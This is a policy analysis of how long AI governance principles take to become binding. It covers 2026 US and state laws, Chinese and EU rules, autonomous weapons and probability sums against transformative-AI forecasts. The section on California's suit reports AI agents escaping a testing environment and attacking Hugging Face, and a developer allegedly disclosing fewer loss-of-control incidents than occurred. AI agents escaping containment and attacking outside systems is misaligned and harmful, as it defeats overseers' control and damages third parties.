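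"Licensing in practice" is a fair description of the summer of 2026, at least for the few companies with the most capable models, though there is some evidence against it. While the controls on Anthropic were in force, Lawfare relayed reports that the government had no plans to use them against other models with similar hacking capabilities. Nobody ordered OpenAI to wait, and Conner allows that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. But a company that has watched the government shut down a rival's product is not free to refuse in the ordinary sense.

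### Whether unpublished rules can make a principle binding

One could argue that the principle of independently checking dangerous models before release became binding on 12 June 2026, when the government showed that it could keep a model off the market. Anthropic withdrew products it wanted to sell, so its conduct no longer depended on goodwill. That date came 7.1 years after the OECD principles.

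The principle is better seen as not yet binding. People can obey a rule only if they can find out what it requires, and a court can review a decision only against some standard. Here the tests are classified and the framework is secret, so a developer cannot know in advance which result would allow a release. Officials could also treat two equally dangerous models differently without outsiders being able to tell. Italy's 2023 order against OpenAI was just as sudden and also applied to one company, but it rested on the published text of the GDPR, so OpenAI could see what it had to change.

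The legal basis is also weak. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created compulsory preclearance without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. On 1 September Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued four federal bodies to make them disclose the framework, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Without a statute, a president can also end the practice at any time.

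A forecaster should therefore record the federal principle as unfinished after 7.5 years and report 7.1 years as the second choice. The two numbers are close, but using 7.1 years would count the task as finished in the United States, while recording it as unfinished after 7.5 years adds to the evidence that it is slow. Even if the administration published the framework tomorrow, it would match the principle only loosely, because the order covers hacking but not other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

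### State laws on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53 too.

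The law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and it places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessment when they release a new model. According to the law firm O’Melveny, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular assessments of the risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to a California Assembly analysis. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

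New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Illinois has since enacted a law as well. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these two laws and California's SB 53 as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These are process rules, which Casper and colleagues expected to be easier to justify under uncertainty than limits on what a model may do. The contrast between SB 53 and SB 1047 suggests that process rules are also easier to enact.

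The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, which exposed a gap in SB 53: developers must report loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote both Californian bills, considers the injury requirement a mistake. Developers also have no duty to report near misses. In August OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. If other developers do the same, an amendment could pass much faster than the original law did.

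The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law, SB 53. The first complaint concerned a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. In the second, described in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the group said that OpenAI had promised risk assessments covering loss of control and then released new models without publishing them. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the plans they publish, so a broken promise can be a violation, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

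#### Attempts to override the states

In 2025 members of Congress tried to stop states from enforcing any AI law for ten years. The California Attorney General and others lobbied against the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws he considered too burdensome.

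An executive order cannot repeal a state law. California was still putting SB 53 into practice in November 2026, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance well beyond its borders. The American child labour law of 1916 was in force for nine months before the Supreme Court struck it down, and SB 53 has already lasted longer. A forecaster should count SB 53 as binding since January 2026 but note that a federal statute could still end it.

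### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI missed earlier signs of an escape and learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had told the public of only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

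The complaint's title page lists two laws, neither of which is about AI. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta mainly argues that OpenAI violated it by misleading people about its safety precautions. The second, public nuisance law, lets officials stop conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. It usually concerns things like polluted water or a blocked road, but the state is applying it to the danger that badly contained agents pose to any computer on the internet.

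California, which is suing OpenAI, accuses the company of withholding details from investigators (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

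The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. A court would have to find 400 violations by one defendant to reach $1 million, the maximum penalty for a single breach of SB 53. The state's more important demands are a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and the surrender of any profits from them.

Dickinson and Frazier argued that judges can extend general law to new technology, and this case will test that claim. California's nuisance provisions date from its Civil Code of 1872. If the court accepts Bonta's theory, the principle that developers must keep dangerous systems under control was in a sense binding in California before anyone wrote it down for AI. If the court rejects the theory, the principle will need a new statute to become binding there. Until the court rules, a forecaster should not count the principle as binding, because its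 legal force rests only on the attorney general's reading of the law.

### China's separate rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, wrote three sets of rules with other agencies between 2021 and 2023.

The first set covers recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos, news or products that an app shows. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and may not use customers' data to charge some of them unfairly high prices. A service that could sway public opinion must register its algorithm with the regulator.

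China's rules on synthetic media, which it calls "deep synthesis", require providers to label realistic fake images, sound and video. Anyone who offers a tool for altering people's faces or voices must tell users to get those people's consent.

China's generative AI rules cover services offered to the Chinese public, but not research that stays inside a company or university. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data and respect personal information. The regulator's April 2023 draft would have required them to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, but the final version, three months later, required them only to take effective measures to improve the data's quality.

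| Rule | Start of the count | Enactment | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, recommendation algorithms | June 2019 | December 2021 (2.5 years) | March 2022 (2.7) |
| China, synthetic media | June 2019 | November 2022 (3.4) | January 2023 (3.6) |
| China, generative AI | June 2019 | July 2023 (4.1) | August 2023 (4.2) |
| California, SB 53 | May 2019 | September 2025 (6.4) | January 2026 (6.6) |
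| New York, RAISE Act | May 2019 | December 2025 (6.6) | January 2027 (7.6, planned) |
| US federal government, checks before release | May 2019 | unfinished | unfinished (7.5 so far) |

California's legislature had already endorsed the Asilomar principles in August 2018, so counting from that resolution adds nine months to the figure for SB 53.

China was fast because its agencies could act without a vote in the legislature, and because recent laws on cybersecurity and personal data already gave them powers and set penalties. Each regulation also covered one kind of service, so regulators did not have to define high-risk AI in general. The regulations applied within two months of enactment, compared with more than two years for most of the EU's AI Act.

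China's rules only partly match the 2019 principles. Labels on fake videos and the option to turn off personalised recommendations serve transparency and autonomy. But the generative AI rules also require output to reflect "core socialist values", which serves political control of speech. The short Chinese lags are good evidence of how fast a government can bind companies when the rules also serve its own power, but weaker evidence of how fast it would adopt a principle that restrains the state, such as a limit on surveillance.

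### Counting from a new capability

China was also the fastest in a 2026 study that timed government responses to six AI milestones in the United States, the EU, Britain and China. The milestones included language models, self-driving cars and protein structure prediction. For each milestone and jurisdiction, the study looked for the dates when the capability was announced, when officials first recognized it and when the first binding rule came. It counted cases without a binding rule in effect by the end of 2025 as unfinished.

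Governments generally noticed new AI capabilities quickly but were slow to turn that recognition into binding rules. Recognition can even come before a system is announced. The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT and 23 months before GPT-4.

In the study, the median wait from announcement to binding rule is 10.2 months in China and between 32.1 and 62.2 months in the EU. When related milestones are merged, the medians are 31 months in China and at least 62 in the EU. The study gives no median for the United States or Britain because too many of their cases were unfinished.

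The two sets differ because one regulation can count as the response to several milestones. China's generative AI rules began to apply on 15 August 2023, 8.5 months after ChatGPT's release and 5.0 months after GPT-4's. Counting the two models separately records one regulation as two quick responses, and the later a model was released, the quicker the response looks.

The merged figures are consistent with treating all the language models as one case, starting with OpenAI's GPT-3 paper of May 2020. China's rules on synthetic media came 31 months after that paper, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models came 62 months after it. China regulated self-driving cars after about nine and a half months and had no rule on protein prediction, which counts as the longest of the three cases, so China's median is 31 months.

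Merging is the sounder method, because a forecaster wants to know how often governments act rather than how many products each act covers. But a median of three cases is very weak evidence. The study's closing date also matters, because SB 53 began to apply the next day, 1 January 2026. A study that ended a week later and included state laws would have had one more American rule to consider.

The study also compares AI with older technologies and finds that AI rules came quickly. It counts 58 years for telephones, from the first patent to the creation of the Federal Communications Commission. That overstates the delay, because Congress had already put interstate telephone companies under a federal regulator in 1910, after 34 years. These counts also can't be compared with the median of 27 years, because they all start from an invention and the median starts from a written principle.

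### Countries without a leading developer

Most governments have to regulate models that companies in other countries build. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions in that position, including the EU, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. It examines whether they have provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting for general-purpose AI.

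Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. The rest were in guidance, strategies, codes and proposals. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. Almost four times as many prohibitions covered what people do with a system as covered what the system can do, so authorities usually have to wait for someone to misuse a system before they can act.

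A count of laws that mention AI would miss all this and make the principles look much closer to being binding than they are. It could also understate their force, because four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI and may be able to act under existing powers, as Italy's data protection authority did.

Data protection law spread partly because other countries copied European law, but Schwab and colleagues report doubts that AI law will spread the same way. Many companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with the GDPR and then used those systems everywhere. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model worldwide and supply the European paperwork only in Europe. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself. Changing a model for each market is expensive, so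 developers that sign the code may end up following it everywhere. This seems right for precautions taken during training, but a company can easily publish its reports only where they are required.

### The Council of Europe convention and the Paris Call

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024, a little over five years after the OECD principles. The EU, Britain and the United States signed that day. The convention enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it then binds only those that have ratified it.

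Ratification would still not end the count for most purposes, because the convention will affect developers only through national law. It obliges governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used, but it lets each of them decide how to deal with private companies, and it has no court or fines of its own. The date to record is therefore the one on which the national law applies. Convention 108, the Council's data protection treaty, also takes effect through national law.

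The Council of Europe's AI convention is also uneven in its reach. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven countries outside the Council took part in the negotiations, including five from Latin America but none from Africa. China did not take part.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 is soft law, so it does not belong in a list of binding rules.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, asked governments to suspend development of such weapons. That November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons.

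Talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began in 2014, and a formal group of government experts took over in 2017. In 2019 the convention's members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule, and several military powers have preferred to rely on the existing laws of war.

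Supporters have therefore also gone to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote but cannot bind its members. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. In November 2025 one of its committees backed another by 156 to 5, but this time the United States voted against it, as did Russia. The UN Secretary-General had asked for a treaty by 2026. The expert group's mandate also ran to 2026, and its work was due before a review conference that November. Even if governments decided to open negotiations, they would still have to write and ratify a treaty.

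The wait is now 13 years, the longest of any AI principle considered here. The large majorities have made little difference because the countries most able to build the weapons are the ones that would have to give something up. The Montreal Protocol overcame a similar problem by cutting non-members off from trade in CFCs, but no group of countries can threaten to cut the United States or Russia off from a supplier they need for their weapons. General AI law is also unlikely to help, since both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention exclude military defence.

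## Comparing the lag with forecasts of transformative AI

A rule can govern how transformative AI arrives only if officials are enforcing it before then. A later rule may still be worth having, but the technology will already be entrenched. Nobody knows when enforcement will begin or when transformative AI will arrive, so a forecaster has to estimate the chance that enforcement will begin first.

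### Combining two uncertain dates

The chance is a sum over all future years:

P(rule first) = Σ P(enforcement begins in year y) × P(no transformative AI by the end of year y)

If there is a 10% chance that enforcement begins in 2030 and a 70% chance that transformative AI has not arrived by the end of that year, then 2030 adds 7 percentage points to the total probability that enforcement comes first. If both happen in the same year, the rule counts as too late. Multiplying the two chances is correct only if the dates are independent.

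Comparing the two medians can give the wrong answer about which event is more likely to come first. Suppose enforcement has a 40% chance of beginning in 2030 and a 60% chance of beginning in 2045, while transformative AI has a 55% chance of arriving in 2040 and a 45% chance of arriving in 2060. The rule comes first if enforcement begins in 2030, or if it begins in 2045 and AI arrives in 2060. The chance of this is 40% + 60% × 45%, or 67%. Yet the median is 2045 for the rule and 2040 for AI, so the rule seems to be five years late.

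### An early forecast and a late one

The early forecast comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Futures Project, a research group, published on 10 November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which they define roughly as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

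Three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely moved. They changed their minds mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. AP (2026) described the pace as about double that of a year earlier. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues convert METR's estimates into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI. In August, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

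The early forecast therefore depends heavily on one report, and outsiders cannot check much of its evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues also tried simpler methods. Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated puts the superhuman researcher in late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work puts it in mid-2028. These methods agree fairly well, but they all assume that recent trends at the leading companies will continue.

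The late forecast comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
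- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave the same 80% and a median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures by 0.8 gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, so quoting 2050 without the condition makes the forecast seem about seven years earlier than it is.

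80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert, found that every group had shortened its estimates of the time to AGI in recent years and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress that followed. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, experts had also underestimated it, and leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow.

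This is a good reason to move the late forecast earlier, especially because the experts answered before that result and METR's report. But Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. People have underestimated AI's capabilities more than the speed of its economic effects.

### From a capable system to a changed society

Both forecasts estimate when AI will reach a capability, not when it will change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of that change will depend more on people and organisations than on the technology. For example, if AI made drug discovery much faster, clinical trials would still take years unless somebody also found a way to test drugs faster. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities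 to keep improving quickly, and they object both to people who ignore such bottlenecks and to people who want to preserve them for their own sake.

They also doubt that AI is close to automating AI research. They see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the research papers that leading AI agents produced in their first test. That result is evidence against there being a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, though agents could improve considerably within a year.

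*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) provides contrary evidence, including Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text before its later training. Loss has kept falling, and Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. A shortage of chips or electricity might therefore slow progress less than one would expect, although Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for research.

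The survey also asked directly about AI's effect on society. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, 24% that it would be comparable to agriculture, and 11% that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. The industrial revolution probably belongs between electricity and agriculture. These forecasts then imply a chance of transformative AI by 2040 between 35%, the sum of the top two levels, and 70%, the sum of all three.

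This is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 derived from the same panel. Experts may expect great changes from systems that fall short of the demanding definition of AGI. The difference may also arise because the survey reported averages for one question and medians for the other. In addition, the AGI question is about when most panelists will agree that a system qualifies, which could be some time after one first does. Readers have misread such questions before, and the institute corrected its own account of one in *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel.

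### The sum for a principle stated in 2019

For a principle that a respected body stated in 2019 and that no authority yet enforces, the historical curve gives a one-in-seven chance of enforcement beginning in each of 2029, 2034, 2037, 2046, 2053 and 2056. The cumulative chance is about 14% by 2029, 29% by 2034 and 43% by 2037. The remaining seventh corresponds to the American privacy law, which is still unfinished, so it adds nothing to these totals.

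Forecasters publish only a few points on each curve, so the calculation has to fill in the rest. For the late forecast, it starts from zero at the end of 2026 and spreads the probability evenly between the dates in the survey. For the early forecast, it takes the middle of the range, a 50% chance by the end of 2027, and then assigns half of the remaining probability to each following two-year period. At first, the calculation treats AI as transformative as soon as AI is capable enough.

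| Enforcement begins | Chance | No AI yet, late forecast | Contribution | No AI yet, early forecast | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 1/7 | 95% | 13.6% | 25% | 3.6% |
| 2034 | 1/7 | 88% | 12.5% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 2037 | 1/7 | 83% | 11.9% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 2046 | 1/7 | 67% | 9.6% | under 1% | 0.0% |
| 2053 | 1/7 | 56% | 8.0% | under 1% | 0.0% |
| 2056 | 1/7 | 52% | 7.4% | under 1% | 0.0% |
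| **Total** | 6/7 | | **63%** | | **4%** |

The probability that the binding rule comes before transformative AI is 63% on the late forecast and 4% on the early one. If the unfinished seventh case became binding in 2072, the earliest year the count allows, the late figure would rise to 68%. Using the ends of the range, 35% and 65%, changes the early figure to 6% and 3%. The assumption about later years matters somewhat more, since the early figure rises to 11% if half of the remaining probability is used up every five years instead of every two.

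A rule that takes effect a few weeks before transformative AI would achieve little. Requiring rules to take effect at least two years before it lowers the late figure from 63% to 60% and the early figure from 4% to 2%.

The largest change comes from separating the arrival of a capable system from its effects on society. If society changes five years after the system appears, the early figure rises from 4% to 19%, and if it changes ten years after, to 36%. Kapoor and colleagues do not give a number of years, so these delays are only illustrations. Disagreement over how quickly organisations can change matters more here than disagreement over whether the system appears in 2027 or 2029.

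The historical curve gives a 43% chance that a rule is enforced by 2037. Using the AGI forecast, the chance that it is enforced by then and before AI arrives is 38%. Using the experts' answers about society in 2040, that chance is 35% if transformative AI has a 35% chance of arriving by 2040, and 27% if it has a 70% chance, assuming the chance of arrival is spread evenly over the years.

### A faster lag based on the European record

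The historical cases are a poor guide where a law already exists. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems in uses such as hiring are already law and are due to apply from December 2027. An illustrative forecast would be a 50% chance that officials begin to enforce them in 2028, a 30% chance that enforcement begins in 2029 after another postponement, and a 20% chance that it comes much later or never.

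A principle that is not yet in a bill would take longer to become binding, even if legislators worked at the EU's speed. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and general enforcement began 5.3 years later. The two sets of duties for high-risk systems are due to apply 6.7 and 7.3 years after the proposal. At that pace, a bill introduced at the start of 2027 would take effect in 2032, 2033 or 2034. The calculation treats these years as equally likely and again assigns a 20% probability to failure or a very long delay.

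| Forecast of transformative AI | Historical lag | Law enacted, waiting to apply | New bill at the EU's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, society changes at once | 4% | 25% | 5% |
| Early, society changes 5 years later | 19% | 80% | 29% |
| Early, society changes 10 years later | 36% | 80% | 80% |
| Late, society changes at once | 63% | 77% | 71% |

The 80% figures are the chance that the law takes effect roughly when expected, since AI never arrives first in those cases.

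If the early forecast is right and society changes at once, legislating at the EU's speed raises the chance that a principle with no bill yet becomes binding in time only from 4% to 5%. *Regulatory lags for New Technology [2013 notes]* warned that, because legislatures respond on the timescale of political cycles, an AI takeoff lasting half a decade or more could happen without any meaningful political control. The AI Act took slightly more than half a decade from proposal to enforcement.

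A forecaster who finds both the early and the late forecast plausible should average the resulting chances rather than the dates. If the early forecast with a five-year delay and the late forecast with no delay get equal weight, the chance is 41% for the historical lag, 79% for the enacted law and 50% for the new bill. Giving the late forecast less than half the weight would be reasonable, because slow forecasts of AI capabilities have often been wrong.

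### Whether the two dates are independent

The calculations so far assume that the arrival dates of transformative AI and the rule are independent. The two dates are probably related, because legislators watch what AI companies do and AI companies respond to legislators.

Suppose transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2050, and a binding rule has a 30% chance of being enforced by 2029 and an 80% chance by 2049. If the two dates are independent, the rule has a 55% chance of coming first, the average of 30% and 80%.

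Now suppose that fast AI progress provokes legislation, so that the chance of a rule by 2029 is 50% if AI arrives in 2030 but only 10% if it arrives in 2050. The average is still 30%, so the forecast for the rule alone does not change. But the probability that the rule comes before AI is now 65%, the average of 50% if AI arrives in 2030 and 80% if it arrives in 2050. If fast progress blocks legislation instead, the 50% and 10% are swapped, and the probability that the rule comes first is 45%.

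There is evidence for both effects. The American government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 because of what they could do, and members of Congress wrote several bills after the break-in at Hugging Face. In a survey of 350 foreign policy experts that the Council on Foreign Relations published in July 2026, more than 70% called a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. Such an accident is more probable once capable systems are in use, so a rule made in response would probably come late, even if it followed the accident quickly.

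Race pressure delays binding rules, because senators who fear losing the lead to China become more reluctant to slow American companies as transformative AI seems closer. The experts in the CFR survey considered an agreement between the United States and China the most likely route to binding international governance, but CFR calls the prospect of one dim. An agreement would remove much of the reason to race, so forecasters should considerably raise their estimate of the chance of binding rules if negotiations began.

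Fast progress seems likely to speed up narrow rules and emergency orders, and to delay rules that would make a country's own developers stop. Assuming that the lag doesn't depend on the speed of AI progress is therefore too pessimistic about a duty to report incidents and too optimistic about a limit on capabilities.

Rules can also delay AI. If a rule slows development only after officials enforce it, the slowdown gives the rule longer to work but doesn't change whether it came before transformative AI. A slowdown that begins before enforcement raises the chance that the rule comes first, mostly for rules that are nearly ready. If developers held back from 2027 and every date in the early forecast moved two years later, that chance would rise from 25% to 65% for the enacted European law, but only from 4% to 9% for a rule that took as long as the historical lag. These figures assume no further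 delay before society changes.

Developers have begun to discuss common limits. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing them on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan welcomed the exchange of data and wrote that developers must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight, but pointed out drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay below the limit while its models became much more capable.

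Such promises would be soft law, so a forecaster should count them as a possible reason to expect transformative AI later, not as enforcement of the principle.

### Whether experts expect governments to keep pace

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues surveyed European specialists on this question in mid-2024, using two rounds of questionnaires, and published the results in *Governing rapid technological change* in December 2025. They invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions, and 29 took part in at least one round.

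In the first round, 81% thought it likely or very likely that over the next ten years AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up, leaving gaps in regulation. Nobody thought it unlikely, and 86% considered it undesirable. But only 22 people answered, so the 81% represents 18 people. Even with a random sample of European experts that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 60% to 95%. This sample was not random, since most of those invited did not reply and only two respondents worked in industry.

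Only 9% of the panel thought it likely that governments would severely restrict larger and more capable models for safety reasons in the next few years. In the second round, 84% said it was important to give the AI Office and national authorities enough resources to keep European regulation up to date. That was a higher share than for any other measure on the list, including a risk-based approach and a definition of AI that does not depend on a particular technology. This fits the history of the British factory laws, in which the lack of inspectors mattered more than the wording of the statute.

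One respondent rejected the premise, arguing that regulation sets out values that new technologies have to meet, so it need not follow each invention. Italy's use of the GDPR against ChatGPT supports this argument, since the law was not written for chatbots. But others on the panel cited ChatGPT as an example of weak enforcement of the same law.

Similarly, only 5% of respondents to the larger and newer CFR survey expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI by 2035. But neither survey can provide a number for the sum, because governments could enforce an important rule in time and still leave gaps elsewhere, which most respondents would presumably count as failing to keep up. The surveys are better evidence that experts see enforcement as the weak point than they are of when any particular rule will become binding.

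### Whether the rule would cover the systems that matter

A rule can take effect before transformative AI arrives and still not apply to it. The European duties for high-risk systems cover software that sorts job applications, but not a model that a company uses to design its next one. The chance that the hiring rules arrive in time, whether 25% or 80%, is therefore irrelevant to the principle that people should control self-improving systems.

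Some of the most capable models never reach customers, or reach them late. Kaplan's data include three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic had released none of them by 5 December, and that the November model scored well above Anthropic's best public one. OpenAI's data also include an unreleased model from November.

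Laws that apply when a product goes on sale can miss AI models that developers keep for their own work. The research exemptions in China's rules and the EU's AI Act may exclude these models, but California's SB 53 requires large developers to report on the risks from them.

But SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, and 机器之心 adds that these included models that advanced the frontier. If California counts operations the same way Anthropic does, those models are below the threshold. Better algorithms have let some of the most capable models stay under such thresholds, whereas Dickinson and Frazier had warned that ordinary models would soon exceed them. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is less likely to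 miss capable models because it presumes systemic risk from 10²⁵ operations and lets the Commission designate models below that level.

Officials also need to know what exists inside a company before they can apply a rule to it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders cannot see this today. It proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. These steps would make a later reporting duty easier to write, but they are voluntary, and the company could withhold results, as it did with METR's.

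A forecaster can account for coverage by multiplying the chance that a rule is enforced before transformative AI by the chance that it would apply to the systems in question. Suppose a reporting law has an 80% chance of being enforced in time, but a 50% chance of covering models kept inside companies. The chance that it binds those models in time is 40%. The chance of coverage is often easier to raise than the chance of timely enforcement, because legislators can change a threshold or a definition in a law that already has an enforcer.
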